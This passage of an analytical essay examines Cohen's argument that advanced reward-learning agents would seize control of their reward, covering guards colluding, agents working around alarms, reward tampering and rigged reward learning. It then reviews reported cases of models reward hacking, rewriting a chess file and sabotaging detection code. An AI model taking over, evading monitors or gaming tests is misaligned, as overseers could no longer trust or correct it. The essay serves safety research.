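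The interviewers also ask why the agent wouldn't change its own code, which seems far easier than overpowering humanity. Cohen replies that a change inside the computer doesn't protect the computer. If people can shut it down the next day, the agent expects little long-term reward, however high the number in its memory is today. The agent also wouldn't discard its proximal model to please its designers, because it expects that rejecting a hypothesis its evidence supports could lose it a great deal of reward.

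Cohen doesn't extend the prediction to every capable agent. He expects no existential risk from merely human-level AI, except through its help in building something more advanced. He also doubts that agents too weak to take over would cause slightly smaller disasters, because doing something visibly bad would get them switched off, and they would lose long-run reward. This reasoning applies only to agents that plan well. A less careful agent might interfere clumsily and get caught.

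The argument depends heavily on the fifth assumption, which sets the burden of proof. It treats our inability to show that something is impossible as a reason to think an advanced agent can do it. This is plausible for an agent that can write messages to millions of people and run programs on the internet. It is clearly wrong for the heating program, whose only actions are four settings of two switches. The first four assumptions could hold even for an agent that has no way to gain lasting control over anything.

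### Could other programs guard the agent?

Cohen argues that building other agents to guard against an advanced agent would fail if the guards are also long-term planners that learn from goal-information. The first four assumptions apply to them too, so they would also interfere with their own rewards if they could. A more advanced agent could offer to secure every agent's reward, and the guards would have no reason to refuse. Two equally matched agents would also have reason to cooperate, because protecting both rewards takes little more effort than protecting one.

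Designers could try to add a guard, a second agent whose goal is to thwart the first. Cohen compares this to two people shooting basketballs at the same basket from opposite sides and hoping that the balls collide above it every time, when a slip by either player lets somebody score. His argument is convincing against guards built like the agent they watch, but it doesn't cover guards with short horizons or guards that only imitate people.

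A tool for inspecting the agent's predictions has a similar limit. Suppose the designers never give a reward above 0.9, and the tool sounds an alarm whenever the agent predicts a reward of 1. If they use the alarm to stop the agent before it acts, they avoid a disaster and learn that the design is unsafe. Cohen would like this to become feasible. But if they build the agent to avoid setting off the alarm, the alarm becomes another part of the environment that the agent has a reason to work around. It could aim for the highest reward that wouldn't set off the alarm.

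### Agents that already know their goal

A chess engine has the rules and a definition of checkmate, so nothing it observes could change what counts as winning. It therefore has no signals about its goal to interfere with. The same would be true of a heating program that had the wiring diagram, the physics of the room and a fixed definition of a warm room. It might still use the thermometer to find out whether the sun was shining, but false readings would only make its plans worse, so it would have a reason to keep the thermometer accurate.

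This protection depends on what the goal refers to as well as on the known rules. Suppose the designers gave the program a complete model of the room, including the code that turns readings into points, and then built it to maximise points. It could calculate, without running any test, that false readings would earn it points. It would have no uncertainty about its goal and would behave like the reinforcement-learning agent in front of the delusion box. A known world-model therefore removes the incentive to falsify readings only if the goal is a state of the world in that model, such as a warm room.

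Hibbard's model-based utility functions are meant to give the same protection in an unknown environment by scoring the world that the agent infers instead of its raw observations. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* calls this the natural way to avoid wireheading. The paper accepts that the agent needs an accurate model, but argues that an agent without one will have simpler and more serious failures. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself. This is a fair point about agents with poor models, but it doesn't help designers ensure that "warm room" refers to the right part of an accurate model.

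### Do trained agents pursue reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that trained agents generally won't pursue reward for its own sake. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. If the task is eating pizza, a reward optimizer would choose the reward over the pizza.

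In a 2023 note, Turner specified that the essay is about *policy-gradient* methods, which let a neural network act and then adjust its weights to make the actions that led to reward more likely. Reward can shape the network this way without the network representing it. Cohen's interviewer compares this to breeding from the best dog in a litter, which works even though no dog knows about the selection. A heating program trained this way might turn on the heater whenever the reading is low, with nothing in its weights that refers to points. If it never interfered with the thermometer during training, reward never strengthened that behaviour.

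The writer gwern disputes how widely this applies. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports his view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would show which ones. Some algorithms explicitly search for plans with high predicted reward, and gwern objects to treating them as minor exceptions. But the method doesn't determine whether an agent pursues reward, since a network trained without an explicit model could still learn to do so, and an agent with a model could learn to pursue something else.

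Turner has since defended the essay against the observation that language models often "reward hack", for example by writing a test's expected answers directly into their code. He says these models find unintended solutions to a task, which differs from trying to maximize the reward signal. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't settle what a more capable agent would do once it understood where its score came from.

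Cohen returns to the series of unfamiliar games, in which a successful player has to treat the score as evidence of what it should do. The player acts the same whether we call this pursuing reward or pursuing success. The score reaches it through some physical process that it could influence. Cohen adds that we needn't know the player's deeper motives, just as we needn't know why Edward Snowden would want to enter the White House to predict that he would probably go to jail if he tried.

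This is a good answer for agents that keep learning what to do from a score, but it is less convincing about the rest of their behavior. Cohen thinks an agent that has found it useful to study reward in new games would at least consider doing so elsewhere, and would find that it works there too. The agent might instead follow the score only inside games, as people usually do. More varied training would make a general habit of studying reward more likely, but the argument doesn't show how varied the training would have to be.

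Part of the dispute is about wording. Turner's supporters would say that an agent simply wants to win at chess, while Cohen would say that it believes reward comes from winning at chess. He considers these the same claim, but prefers his wording because it makes clear that the agent must be so strongly biased towards the distal model that it ignores the alternative without testing it. On this reading, Turner is denying the third assumption, and the question becomes whether training produces such a bias in agents that understand cameras and computers.

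### The monk and the narcotics

One reader objects to Cohen with the example of a monk who knows that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation. The monk declines them because they would replace his present goals, such as seeing other people smile, with a craving for the drug. An advanced agent might similarly understand that controlling its reward signal would produce more reward, but leave the signal alone to protect its existing goals.

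Cohen replies that his first assumption requires the agent to actually investigate where its reward comes from, not just to be able to. He regrets that the wording doesn't make this clearer. The monk is therefore an exception to the assumption, but the reply doesn't show that advanced agents won't be like the monk.

His other reply is that people are poor models of reinforcement learners. Evolution gave us some drives directly, such as attraction to other people, so we didn't have to learn all our goals from reward. To that extent we resemble the program with a fixed definition of a warm room. He accuses Turner and Pope of assuming that the brain learns only by reinforcement. The reader who described the monk calls this a misunderstanding, because Turner and Pope's account also includes learning by prediction and reward circuits built in by the genes. The reader seems to be right about what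 Turner and Pope wrote, but a brain with built-in drives still differs from a program that receives all the information about its goal through one channel.

Evolution raises a related doubt because it selects for leaving descendants, yet few people care about that in itself. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and can select only on lives that people have actually lived. Sperm banks haven't existed long enough for it to adapt human behavior to them. A training algorithm with a model of the world could simulate sperm banks, identify policies that would fail to take advantage of them, and correct those policies in advance. He therefore expects future algorithms to be much faster than evolution at discarding policies that miss out on reward. His prediction depends on designers using such algorithms and on the simulated situations including chances to interfere with the reward.

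An agent like the monk might still interfere with the signal. Pope says an AI would probably want control of its reward button, if only to prevent changes to its values that it wouldn't endorse. He calls this power-seeking instead of reward-seeking. Both sides then agree that the agent might interfere, but disagree about what it would do with the button. The monk would keep the button from being pressed at the wrong time, while Cohen's agent would keep the reward at its maximum.

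### Does ambiguity or power-seeking do the work?

A Hear This Idea interviewer asks whether the two models of reward matter. An agent that fully accepted the intended goal might still take power to stop people from interrupting it.

Cohen agrees that it might. But if the agent is convinced that its reward depends only on the number on the magic box, any power it takes has to go towards improving the world. If its reward depends instead on how satisfied a particular person is, taking over the world would be a bad plan, because that person probably wouldn't be satisfied with it. Under the proximal model, nobody's satisfaction limits what the agent does. Cohen thinks the catastrophe requires both that the agent take seriously the idea that reward comes from a nearby physical process and that it be able to gain enough power to control that process.

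The ambiguity therefore explains how an agent with carefully chosen rewards could end up with a goal that leaves people out, and power-seeking explains why the result would be so bad. Thorstad objected to the power-seeking theorem that counting reward functions is little evidence of which goals training produces. Cohen's argument avoids this objection because it names a particular goal and gives a reason to expect it. But it assumes the agent pursues only reward, so, like the theorem, it is open to the doubt that an agent's other goals might hold it back.

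### Agents that influence which goal they learn

An agent can also manipulate its goal without any false readings, by choosing which evidence to collect. Suppose a heating program can ask either of two occupants what temperature to aim for, and adopts the first answer it hears. One occupant always says 17 degrees and the other always says 20. If 17 is easier to maintain, the program gets more reward by asking the occupant who says 17, even though it learns nothing about what temperature the household prefers.

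Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study such agents mathematically. Like Dewey's value learner, the agent judges each plan by the reward functions it would come to believe in if it followed that plan. Its actions affect the history, which determines how probable each reward function is, so the agent can raise its expected score by choosing actions that make an easily satisfied reward function more probable.

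They call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone settles which reward function is right, and the agent's history is only evidence about the environment. They call it *unriggable* if no policy can change the average reward function that the agent expects to learn. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still let the agent switch to an easier goal. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it may choose to have the goals swapped, so that it will want the other side to win. Whether or not it swaps, its goal is equally likely to be a win for white or a win for black, so the process is unriggable. The program chooses the swap because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

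The experiment takes place on a four-by-three grid. The agent can collect money, worth 10 points if it should be a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 point if it should be a doctor. It loses 0.1 points for every move. Its father stands next to its starting square and its mother two squares away on the other side, and the first parent it visits tells it which career is correct. If it asks neither parent, it gives each career a probability of one half.

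Armstrong and colleagues compared this standard agent with a *counterfactual* agent, which pursues the goal its mother would have named if it had gone straight to her. They treated the mother's answer as correct and trained each agent a thousand times in every setting.

| What the parents say | What the standard agent does | Its score by its own count | Its true score | The counterfactual agent's score |
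|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks neither and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answers at random | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both give the same random answer | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first setting, the agent already knows what its mother will say, but it walks to her and back because the banker's reward function only counts once she has answered. Going straight to the money would have scored higher under either reward function. In the second, the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor", so it avoids asking, because half of the banker's 10 points is worth more to it than the doctor's single point. The third setting is unriggable, but the agent saves two moves by asking the wrong parent. The agent learns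 as its designers intended only in the last setting, where the process is uninfluenceable.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy give up reward with certainty, whichever of those functions applied. The pointless walk to the mother is an example. In the experiment, a standard learning algorithm found the manipulative policies by maximising that expected score, which shows that the incentive needs neither a sensor that the agent can fool nor confusion about the facts. But the grid is tiny, and the designers gave the agent the rule that makes manipulation raise its expected score, so the experiment can't show how often real systems would behave this way.

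### Tampering with the reward function and its inputs

In the heating program, the line of code that awards a point at 20 degrees is a *reward function*, and the thermometer reading is its input. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering with the function from tampering with its input. Lowering the threshold in the code would be *reward function tampering*. Causing a false thermometer reading would be *input tampering*, because the code would still work as written.

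One method is to draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, which shows how the agent's actions lead to its rewards. If no path from an action to a reward passes through the reward function, the agent has no reason to influence that function as a means to more reward. If such a path exists, the agent might have a reason to, so the method can prove that the incentive is absent, however capable the agent becomes, but not that it is present.

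In their example, an agent on a grid can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. The reward function changes to the correct one if the agent passes the user. The agent can also alter the reward function itself on two squares. The best policy for a standard reinforcement learner is to make the function reward both objects and then collect both.

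Under *current-reward-function optimisation*, the agent judges every future situation by the reward function it has now, which removes its incentive to change that function. A heating program of this kind would gain nothing by lowering the threshold for earning points to 15 degrees, because a room at 15 degrees would still earn no points under its current reward function. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the idea for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code.

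There are two versions, which treat corrections differently. One version takes into account that a new reward function would change its later actions. On the grid, it leaves the reward squares alone but avoids the user, so it keeps collecting rocks. The other version plans as if its present reward function would govern all its future actions. It neither alters the reward function nor avoids the user, and it accepts a correction if one comes. Everitt and colleagues prove these results under assumptions that may not fully hold in practice. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions.

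Cohen objects that the agent would still have a reason to control its inputs, since its current reward function gives a high score to any high reading, whatever the source. Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate problem. Their main answer is to calculate reward from the agent's beliefs about the world, as Hibbard proposed. If the agent believes that the room is cold, it gets no reward for a false reading. Cohen thinks this solution is unworkable in general because it requires a known environment. That objection is too strong, since Everitt and colleagues do allow the agent to learn its model. But the reward function must then interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, which is again the unsolved problem of matching a goal to a learned model.

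### Designs that avoid the conclusion

Cohen recommends looking for designs that break at least one of the six assumptions. Adding more oversight to an agent that satisfies all of them doesn't change its incentives. The abstract of the 2022 paper lists short horizons, imitation, quantilisation, risk aversion and inverse reinforcement learning as approaches, and mentions concerns about each. An agent that infers its goal from human behavior still has to consider the same two models, so inverse reinforcement learning breaks an assumption only if the agent finds the proximal model very implausible from the start.

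| Design | How the prediction changes | Assumption it breaks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | The agent has little reason to test, or to secure rewards in the distant future | 4, because a test uses up more of the time that counts | No long-term plans |
| Imitation | It does what a person would probably do | None; it isn't maximising goal-information, so the argument doesn't apply | Ability stays close to the human level |
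| Quantilisation | It chooses from the better part of what a person might do | 2 | Limited ability, and danger if the imitation is uncertain |
| Pessimism | It avoids new actions that might turn out badly | 2 | It needs a mentor and may miss improvements |
| No further view of rewards | It can't test the two models, and serves both | 4, because no test is possible | It can't refine its goal |
| Counterfactual rewards | The rewards it actually receives can't shift its belief towards the proximal model | 4, because a test can't change the beliefs it acts on | Heavy computation, and it may ignore real corrections |
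| Current-reward-function optimisation | It has no reason to alter its reward function, but may still control the inputs | None, unless the environment is known | It plans only for its present goal |

The heating program's test was worthwhile only if it had at least 37 rounds to benefit, so with a horizon of 10 it would skip the test and heat the room. Cohen finds it hard to imagine that an agent concerned only with the next hour's reward would try to take over the world. He is less comfortable with longer horizons, and warns that designers must also consider whether the agent could affect how the system measures the hour. He has proposed isolating a short-horizon agent with a human operator and counting only rewards that arrive before the operator leaves. This could make the fifth assumption false as well, since the agent could not affect the outside world until the operator left. The agent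 might still mislead the operator, and people outside would benefit only from what the operator had understood. The agent could learn from earlier sessions, because how much it remembers doesn't depend on how far ahead it plans.

Cohen would prefer that people use only imitation. No human has ever taken over the world, so an imitator that did so would be making an obvious prediction error. He acknowledges that other safety researchers disagree with him about how advanced imitators would behave.

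A *quantiliser* tries to do somewhat better than imitation. It takes the actions a person might take and chooses from, say, the best tenth by reward. This works well if the imitation is exact. But suppose the imitator can't rule out some strange plan and gives it a probability of one in a million, while the quantiliser chooses from the best trillionth. The plan then has a million times the probability of that whole slice, so if it scores highest, the quantiliser will pick it, just as an ordinary maximiser would. Cohen suggests an imitator that asks for another demonstration instead of spreading probability over actions it knows nothing about.

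The pessimistic agent declines a test that might end badly. On Hear This Idea, Cohen praises a related but more practical method called RAMBO, by Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes. It trains a policy to maximise reward while a model of the environment learns to minimise that reward and still fit past data. Cohen finds it plausible that a much larger version could be both safe and better than people, but this has not been demonstrated.

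An agent that stops seeing rewards keeps the probabilities it had for the two models. A heating program that gives the distal model a probability of 0.9 and the proximal model 0.1 would still heat the room. If it could also secure a high reading without making the room colder, it would do both, because it would expect 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.82 points per round, compared with 0.8 for heating alone. Cohen thinks that a sufficiently capable agent could nearly maximise both goals at once, so it might keep interfering while also devoting a large share of the resources to the intended goal. That would be much better than an agent pursuing the proximal goal alone, but it depends on the two goals not competing for the same things.

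The counterfactual agent in Everitt's thesis estimates the rewards it would have seen under a fixed policy that the designers know to be safe, such as leaving the caretaker's settings unchanged. A safe policy doesn't interfere with the thermometer, so the rewards it would have produced can't favour the proximal model. However, the agent may ignore a correction that people would make only because of something it actually did. It also can no longer learn some facts about its goal once it departs from the safe policy to do useful work. Armstrong and colleagues note more generally that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one have to decide a lot in advance, including what counts as asking a parent.

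## What do the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 show?

The agents in the theory get their goals from formulas, rewards or people's behavior, but many AI agents now in use get theirs from a sentence that somebody types. A *language model*, a neural network trained to predict text, takes in the sentence and chooses the agent's actions.

### What does a written instruction supply?

On the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen asked where a string of text would go in the program that selects an agent's actions. In a language-model agent, it goes in with the percepts. The model takes in the text so far, including the instruction and the results of earlier actions, and assigns a probability to each possible next word. A surrounding program, called a *harness*, carries out any command the model writes and adds the result to the text. The instruction becomes part of the history, and the model's weights determine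 how it affects what the model writes next.

Cohen explains in the same interview where such weights come from. GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 learned to predict the next word from the words before it. For ChatGPT, the developers also labelled some text as good or bad, and the model learned to write text that was plausible and likely to earn a high rating. Users cannot enter rewards as they go along, so the model has to get from their sentences the feedback that the heating program gets from points.

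Training avoids Cohen's objection for many ordinary tasks, but it doesn't produce a definition of the goal that designers can check. They find out how a model interprets an instruction mainly by giving it the instruction and observing what it does.

Suppose a language model runs the house with the two unlabelled switches, and the occupant types "it's stuffy in here". Like the open window, this is evidence that the occupant prefers 17 degrees to 20. The designers of a value learner would have to supply the probability that each kind of occupant would type this, but a language model has learned something like those probabilities from the many complaints about rooms in its training text.

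The model can't learn from that text which switch runs this particular heater. It has to press one and check the thermometer, unless the occupant adds "the heater is on the left". People can therefore tell the model about the environment as well as the goal, but only facts that somebody already knows.

Instructions also reach the agent through a physical channel, so the distal and proximal models apply to them. The goal may be to do what the occupant wants, with the text as evidence of that, or to obey whatever text arrives. These goals call for different actions when an agent opens a web page on which a stranger has planted a command, known as *prompt injection*. OpenAI claims that its GPT-6 Astra model is substantially better at understanding what users intend. If so, Astra should make fewer mistakes about the goal, but it would still have to find out which actions achieve it.

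### A game without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of AI benchmarks, released a test made up of new video games, described in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest only covers how to reply and what carries over to the next turn, so the agent has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning.

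Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the agent has up to five keys and may also be able to undo an action or click on a cell. Nothing happens between its turns, so it isn't penalised for thinking slowly. The designers used no letters, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go". Players can rely only on basic ideas, for example that objects persist and collide, or that some of them pursue goals. The designers also simulated random play, which by their threshold should beat a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. The first level of each game is an exception because it serves as a tutorial, and luck is sometimes enough to beat it.

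According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), each action in an ARC-AGI-3 game returns only the new picture, in text form, and the number of the current level. The agent can learn about its goal from the level number, because an increase is evidence that something it just did was what the game required. This evidence is sparse because the number may stay the same for dozens of actions.

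The score for a level depends on how many actions the agent took to complete it:

S = (h / a)²

Here a is the agent's number of actions and h is the human baseline, roughly the median number of actions among people who completed that level. A cap limits the credit for beating the baseline, and an unfinished level scores nothing. If people needed 20 actions and the agent needed 30, it scores 44%. If the agent needed 100, it scores 4%, and at about that point the testers stop the run to save money. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, an agent that matched people on the first two and then got stuck would score 3/15, or 20%.

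Under this scoring, each experiment lowers an agent's score, but an agent that experiments too little never learns the rules. The heating program faced the same trade-off when deciding whether to try the boiler.

The Foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that, of the ten members of the public who tried each game, at least two completed every level. The designers dropped any game that didn't meet this standard. A typical person does much worse. From the official records, OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones used for official results.

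### From below 1% to nearly 100%

The best model at the March release was Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50% according to the April revision of the paper. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Original prompt |
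| About 1 June | Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Revised prompt |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard harness |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Tested only at "high" reasoning effort |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard harness |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter harness |

The first row isn't strictly comparable with the later ones. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new prompt that explicitly invited models to write down information for later turns. Retesting the six earlier models would have cost about $40,000, so ARC Prize kept their old scores. Opus 5 was still a large advance by July. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that it completed five public games no model had beaten before.

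The gap between Astra's two scores comes mostly from memory. When GPT-5.6 Sol did badly in July, OpenAI reviewed its attempts and found two features of the official harness that were hurting its performance. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving it with its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. It also dropped the oldest moves once the text exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI reran the public games, this time keeping the reasoning and summarising old material instead of cutting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

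An agent that loses part of its history can lose what it has learned. If the heating program lost the record that the left switch hadn't warmed the room, it would have no reason to avoid pressing that switch again. ARC-AGI-3 was meant to test learning, but in July it also tested how well a model could leave useful notes for itself.

ARC Prize's Standard harness keeps only the notes a model chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations, using features designed by the model's developer. With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort, even "none". In the Standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and it scored higher at "none" (35.2%) than at "low" (17.5%), possibly because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.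 ARC Prize doesn't test this explanation.

For comparing models, the Standard harness figures are better because every company's model gets the same simple interface. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% in the adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness, which makes the advance look larger than it was. The common interface may also not have been equally fair to every company. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features Claude's offered.

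The adapter's result seems more informative about whether a system can learn an unfamiliar environment, because the human testers also remembered their reasoning from one move to the next. Preserving a model's memory is also very different from giving it a strategy. In one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% alone and 97.1% in a harness that researchers had built with a few of the public games in mind. In another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The first result shows that the model could perceive the grid and work the controls, but the researchers had already done much of the learning.

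By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed several other models at or near the maximum, with GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list doesn't give the harness, but its entry for GPT-6 matches the adapter result, so these scores shouldn't be compared with the 62.7% result.

Other recent models still scored very low on ARC-AGI-3. Meta's Muse Spark Open got 0.42%, compared with 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1, an older test in which the solver infers a rule from a few worked examples. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3 and 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the agent has to produce its own informative examples instead of being given them. The low scores suggest that this is a separate skill from inferring a rule, although differences in memory between harnesses could account for some of the gap.

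### What did Astra learn, and when?

Astra's notes recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which control did what, in a compressed notation it made up for each game. One note links three controls to the coordinates the agent has to click. In a separate test, Astra could also write and run code. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and moving guards. Another program compared predictions with observations.

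The theorem on world-models shows that a competent agent's policy contains a model, but not whether the agent plans with it. Here an agent wrote its model as code, tested it and used it to choose moves. An agent's notes can be incomplete or misleading about the computation that produced them, but the code is harder to dismiss because its output helped determine the agent's moves.

Astra also learned quickly. In the adapter at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. Once a leading model worked out how a game behaved, it usually finished in about as many actions as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing much more trial and error than people, even when they succeeded.

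Some of the learning may have happened before the test. The Foundation believes that leading models had already learned from many puzzles like those in its two older benchmarks. Its evidence includes a reasoning trace in which Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. Developers could also train models on large numbers of games like those in ARC-AGI-3. Like the heating program after a million houses, such a model would learn faster but would still have to discover the rules of the next game. The designers deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, which should limit the advantage of such training.

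It is also unclear whether models learn the way people do. The official human data are replays of players' actions, which don't show what the players were thinking. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) adds recordings of people thinking aloud as they play, so researchers can compare the players' reasoning with published model runs.

The games are also much simpler than a house. Their rules are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same effect, and an agent never has to repeat a fair test because of noise, as it might with a thermometer in a house. Players can often undo a mistake or restart the level. Some levels limit the number of lives, but nothing an agent does can ruin all its future games. ARC Prize stresses that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. The results are strong evidence that current systems can infer rules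 and goals from percepts when experiments are safe, but we can't infer much from them about how these systems would experiment around a boiler that might explode.

### Do agents pursue the task or the score?

ARC-AGI-3 can't distinguish an agent that wants to win from one that wants a higher level number. The models never see their efficiency score, and the level number goes up exactly when they complete a level, so both agents would play identically. Similarly, the goals "get the coin" and "go to the end" both fitted the training levels in CoinRun.

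Programming tasks are more revealing, because an agent can often see the code that will score it and sometimes change it. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by Von Arx, Chan and Barnes of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 model had to write a faster program. The model searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned that. METR found reward hacking in 39 of 128 runs on one set of research tasks, where the model could see the whole scoring function, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs on a larger and more varied set.

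Models continued to cheat in 2026. METR reported cheating by a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June. In August, it concluded that a group of OpenAI agents had broken the rules of an evaluation mainly to learn how its scoring worked.

These findings fit Cohen's prediction that capable agents will investigate where their reward comes from, but they also fit less worrying explanations. Suppose the language model in the house has a robot arm, and the occupant asks it to "get the thermometer to 20 degrees". It warms the thermometer by putting a mug of tea beside it. The model may be trying to earn points, or it may have taken the request literally. Or training may have rewarded similar shortcuts so often that it now takes them without regard to points.

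A model may well misread a loosely worded instruction. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) asked models to win against a powerful chess engine and gave them access to the computer running the game. Some reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, often tampered with the game unprompted, for example by rewriting the file that held the position. Older models such as GPT-4o did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. A person told to "win" would assume this meant within the rules of chess, but the instruction didn't include that condition.

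The METR experiment with o3 counts against this explanation for that model. Researchers asked o3 ten times whether its behavior matched what the user had intended, and it answered "no" every time. This is good evidence that o3 could recognise the user's intention, but weaker evidence that the intention influenced its choice during the task, because the question itself may have prompted the model to consider it.

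*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed more of the ambiguity by altering programming tasks so that the automatic tests contradicted the written description, and telling models to follow the description. A program that follows the description must fail the tests, so every pass is a case of cheating. GPT-5 passed the tests on 76% of the tasks in one version of the benchmark. Stricter instructions almost eliminated its cheating on a set of short problems but helped much less on larger ones. Some models also cheated considerably less when they could stop and refer the problem to a person. Some of the cheating therefore came from unclear priorities, or from having no acceptable way to give up.

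### Habits that spread

In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models on about a thousand examples of cheating at small, harmless tasks, such as stuffing an essay with keywords that the grader was known to count. The models then also cheated on new kinds of tasks. Given a choice of graders, they tended to prefer the less knowledgeable one, and when they could write their own reward function, they wrote one that gave them high rewards.

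A habit of using keywords can't explain the models' choice of grader. They had learned something more general, closer to "do what scores well". But the researchers trained them only on examples of cheating, so the experiment shows that training can produce this disposition, not how often ordinary training does.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a setup closer to ordinary training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement on real programming tasks vulnerable to those tricks. The model learned to use them, and at about the same point it began to behave badly in tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. In one test, while working on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code in 12% of runs.

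Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the wider bad behavior, though the model went on cheating. The rewards were the same with or without that statement, so rewards alone didn't determine what the model learned. With permission, cheating was evidence of an agent that does what it was asked rather than one that breaks rules. This favours Turner's side of the dispute over whether reward is the target, since the training produced something other than a plain desire for reward. It doesn't refute Cohen, whose argument concerns agents that keep learning about their goal, but it makes a model's goal harder to infer from what it was rewarded for.

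### Which observations would separate the explanations?

In the house with the robot arm, the three explanations predict different things when the conditions change.

| Change | If it seeks points | If it took the request literally | If it has a trained habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The occupant forbids tricks with the thermometer | It continues where tricks still pay | It stops | It may continue |
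| Points now come from a cold reading | It cools the thermometer | It still raises the reading | It still uses the mug |
| Points stop for good | It loses interest in the mug | It still uses the mug | It still uses the mug |
| An unfamiliar way to fake the reading appears | It tries it if the test is cheap | It uses it if the request seems to allow it | It ignores it |

The first change is the easiest to make, but its results are the least conclusive. An agent that seeks points may also obey the ban, because it expects to lose points if the occupant notices. When stricter wording reduces cheating, as it did in *ImpossibleBench*, the model may have misunderstood the original request or concluded that cheating would no longer be rewarded.

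Changing what earns points is a better test. If an agent keeps pursuing points even when that means disobeying a clear instruction and doing things training never rewarded, its behavior is hard to explain as literal-mindedness or habit. The agent has to know about the change, though, or the test will show only what it learned earlier. In the chess and programming experiments, researchers mostly kept the scoring fixed and looked for shortcuts, so the results can show that a model cheats but not why.

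### Can models learn from rewards in their context?

Moving the points works only on models that respond to rewards they receive during a task, while their weights stay fixed. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having models choose between buttons that give rewards at different, unknown rates. This is like the heating program's problem, with more switches and noisier feedback. The only tested combination of model and prompt that explored reliably was GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning and a summary of past results prepared by the researchers' program. Most of the others could settle on a button too early and never return to a better one. As in ARC-AGI-3, performance depended greatly on how the history was presented to the model.

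In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) had more success with longer tasks. They asked a model for an answer, gave the answer a numerical score, and put both into the prompt for the next attempt. Over repeated rounds, answers improved in arithmetic puzzles, creative writing and simulated science experiments. In some cases, they improved even when the model scored its own answers.

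So language models can use a score as evidence about what to do next, without any change to their weights. ARC-AGI-3 is further evidence of this, since its players had to learn from a level number that rarely changed. Cohen's argument requires this ability, but it also requires the agent to pursue the score when the score conflicts with the task, and none of these experiments tested such a conflict. A model that raises its score on a creative-writing task may only be using the score as advice about good writing.

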